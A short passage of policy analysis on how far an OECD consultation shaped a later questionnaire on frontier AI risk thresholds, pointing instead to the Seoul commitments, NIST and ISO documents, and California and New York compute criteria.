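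The questionnaire's wording suggests another origin. Its phrase about severe risks "unless adequately mitigated" closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul two months before the consultation opened. The note to the question cites those commitments and risk management documents from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but not the OECD's study.

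Other similarities are equally weak evidence of the consultation's influence. The questionnaire has a box for risks from interactions among AI agents, which one respondent had raised, but AI agents had become far more common by 2026 and the OECD had other reasons to ask about them. California and New York combined training compute with a second criterion, as 26 respondents had wanted in some form, but Heim and Koessler had warned against relying on compute alone before the consultation.
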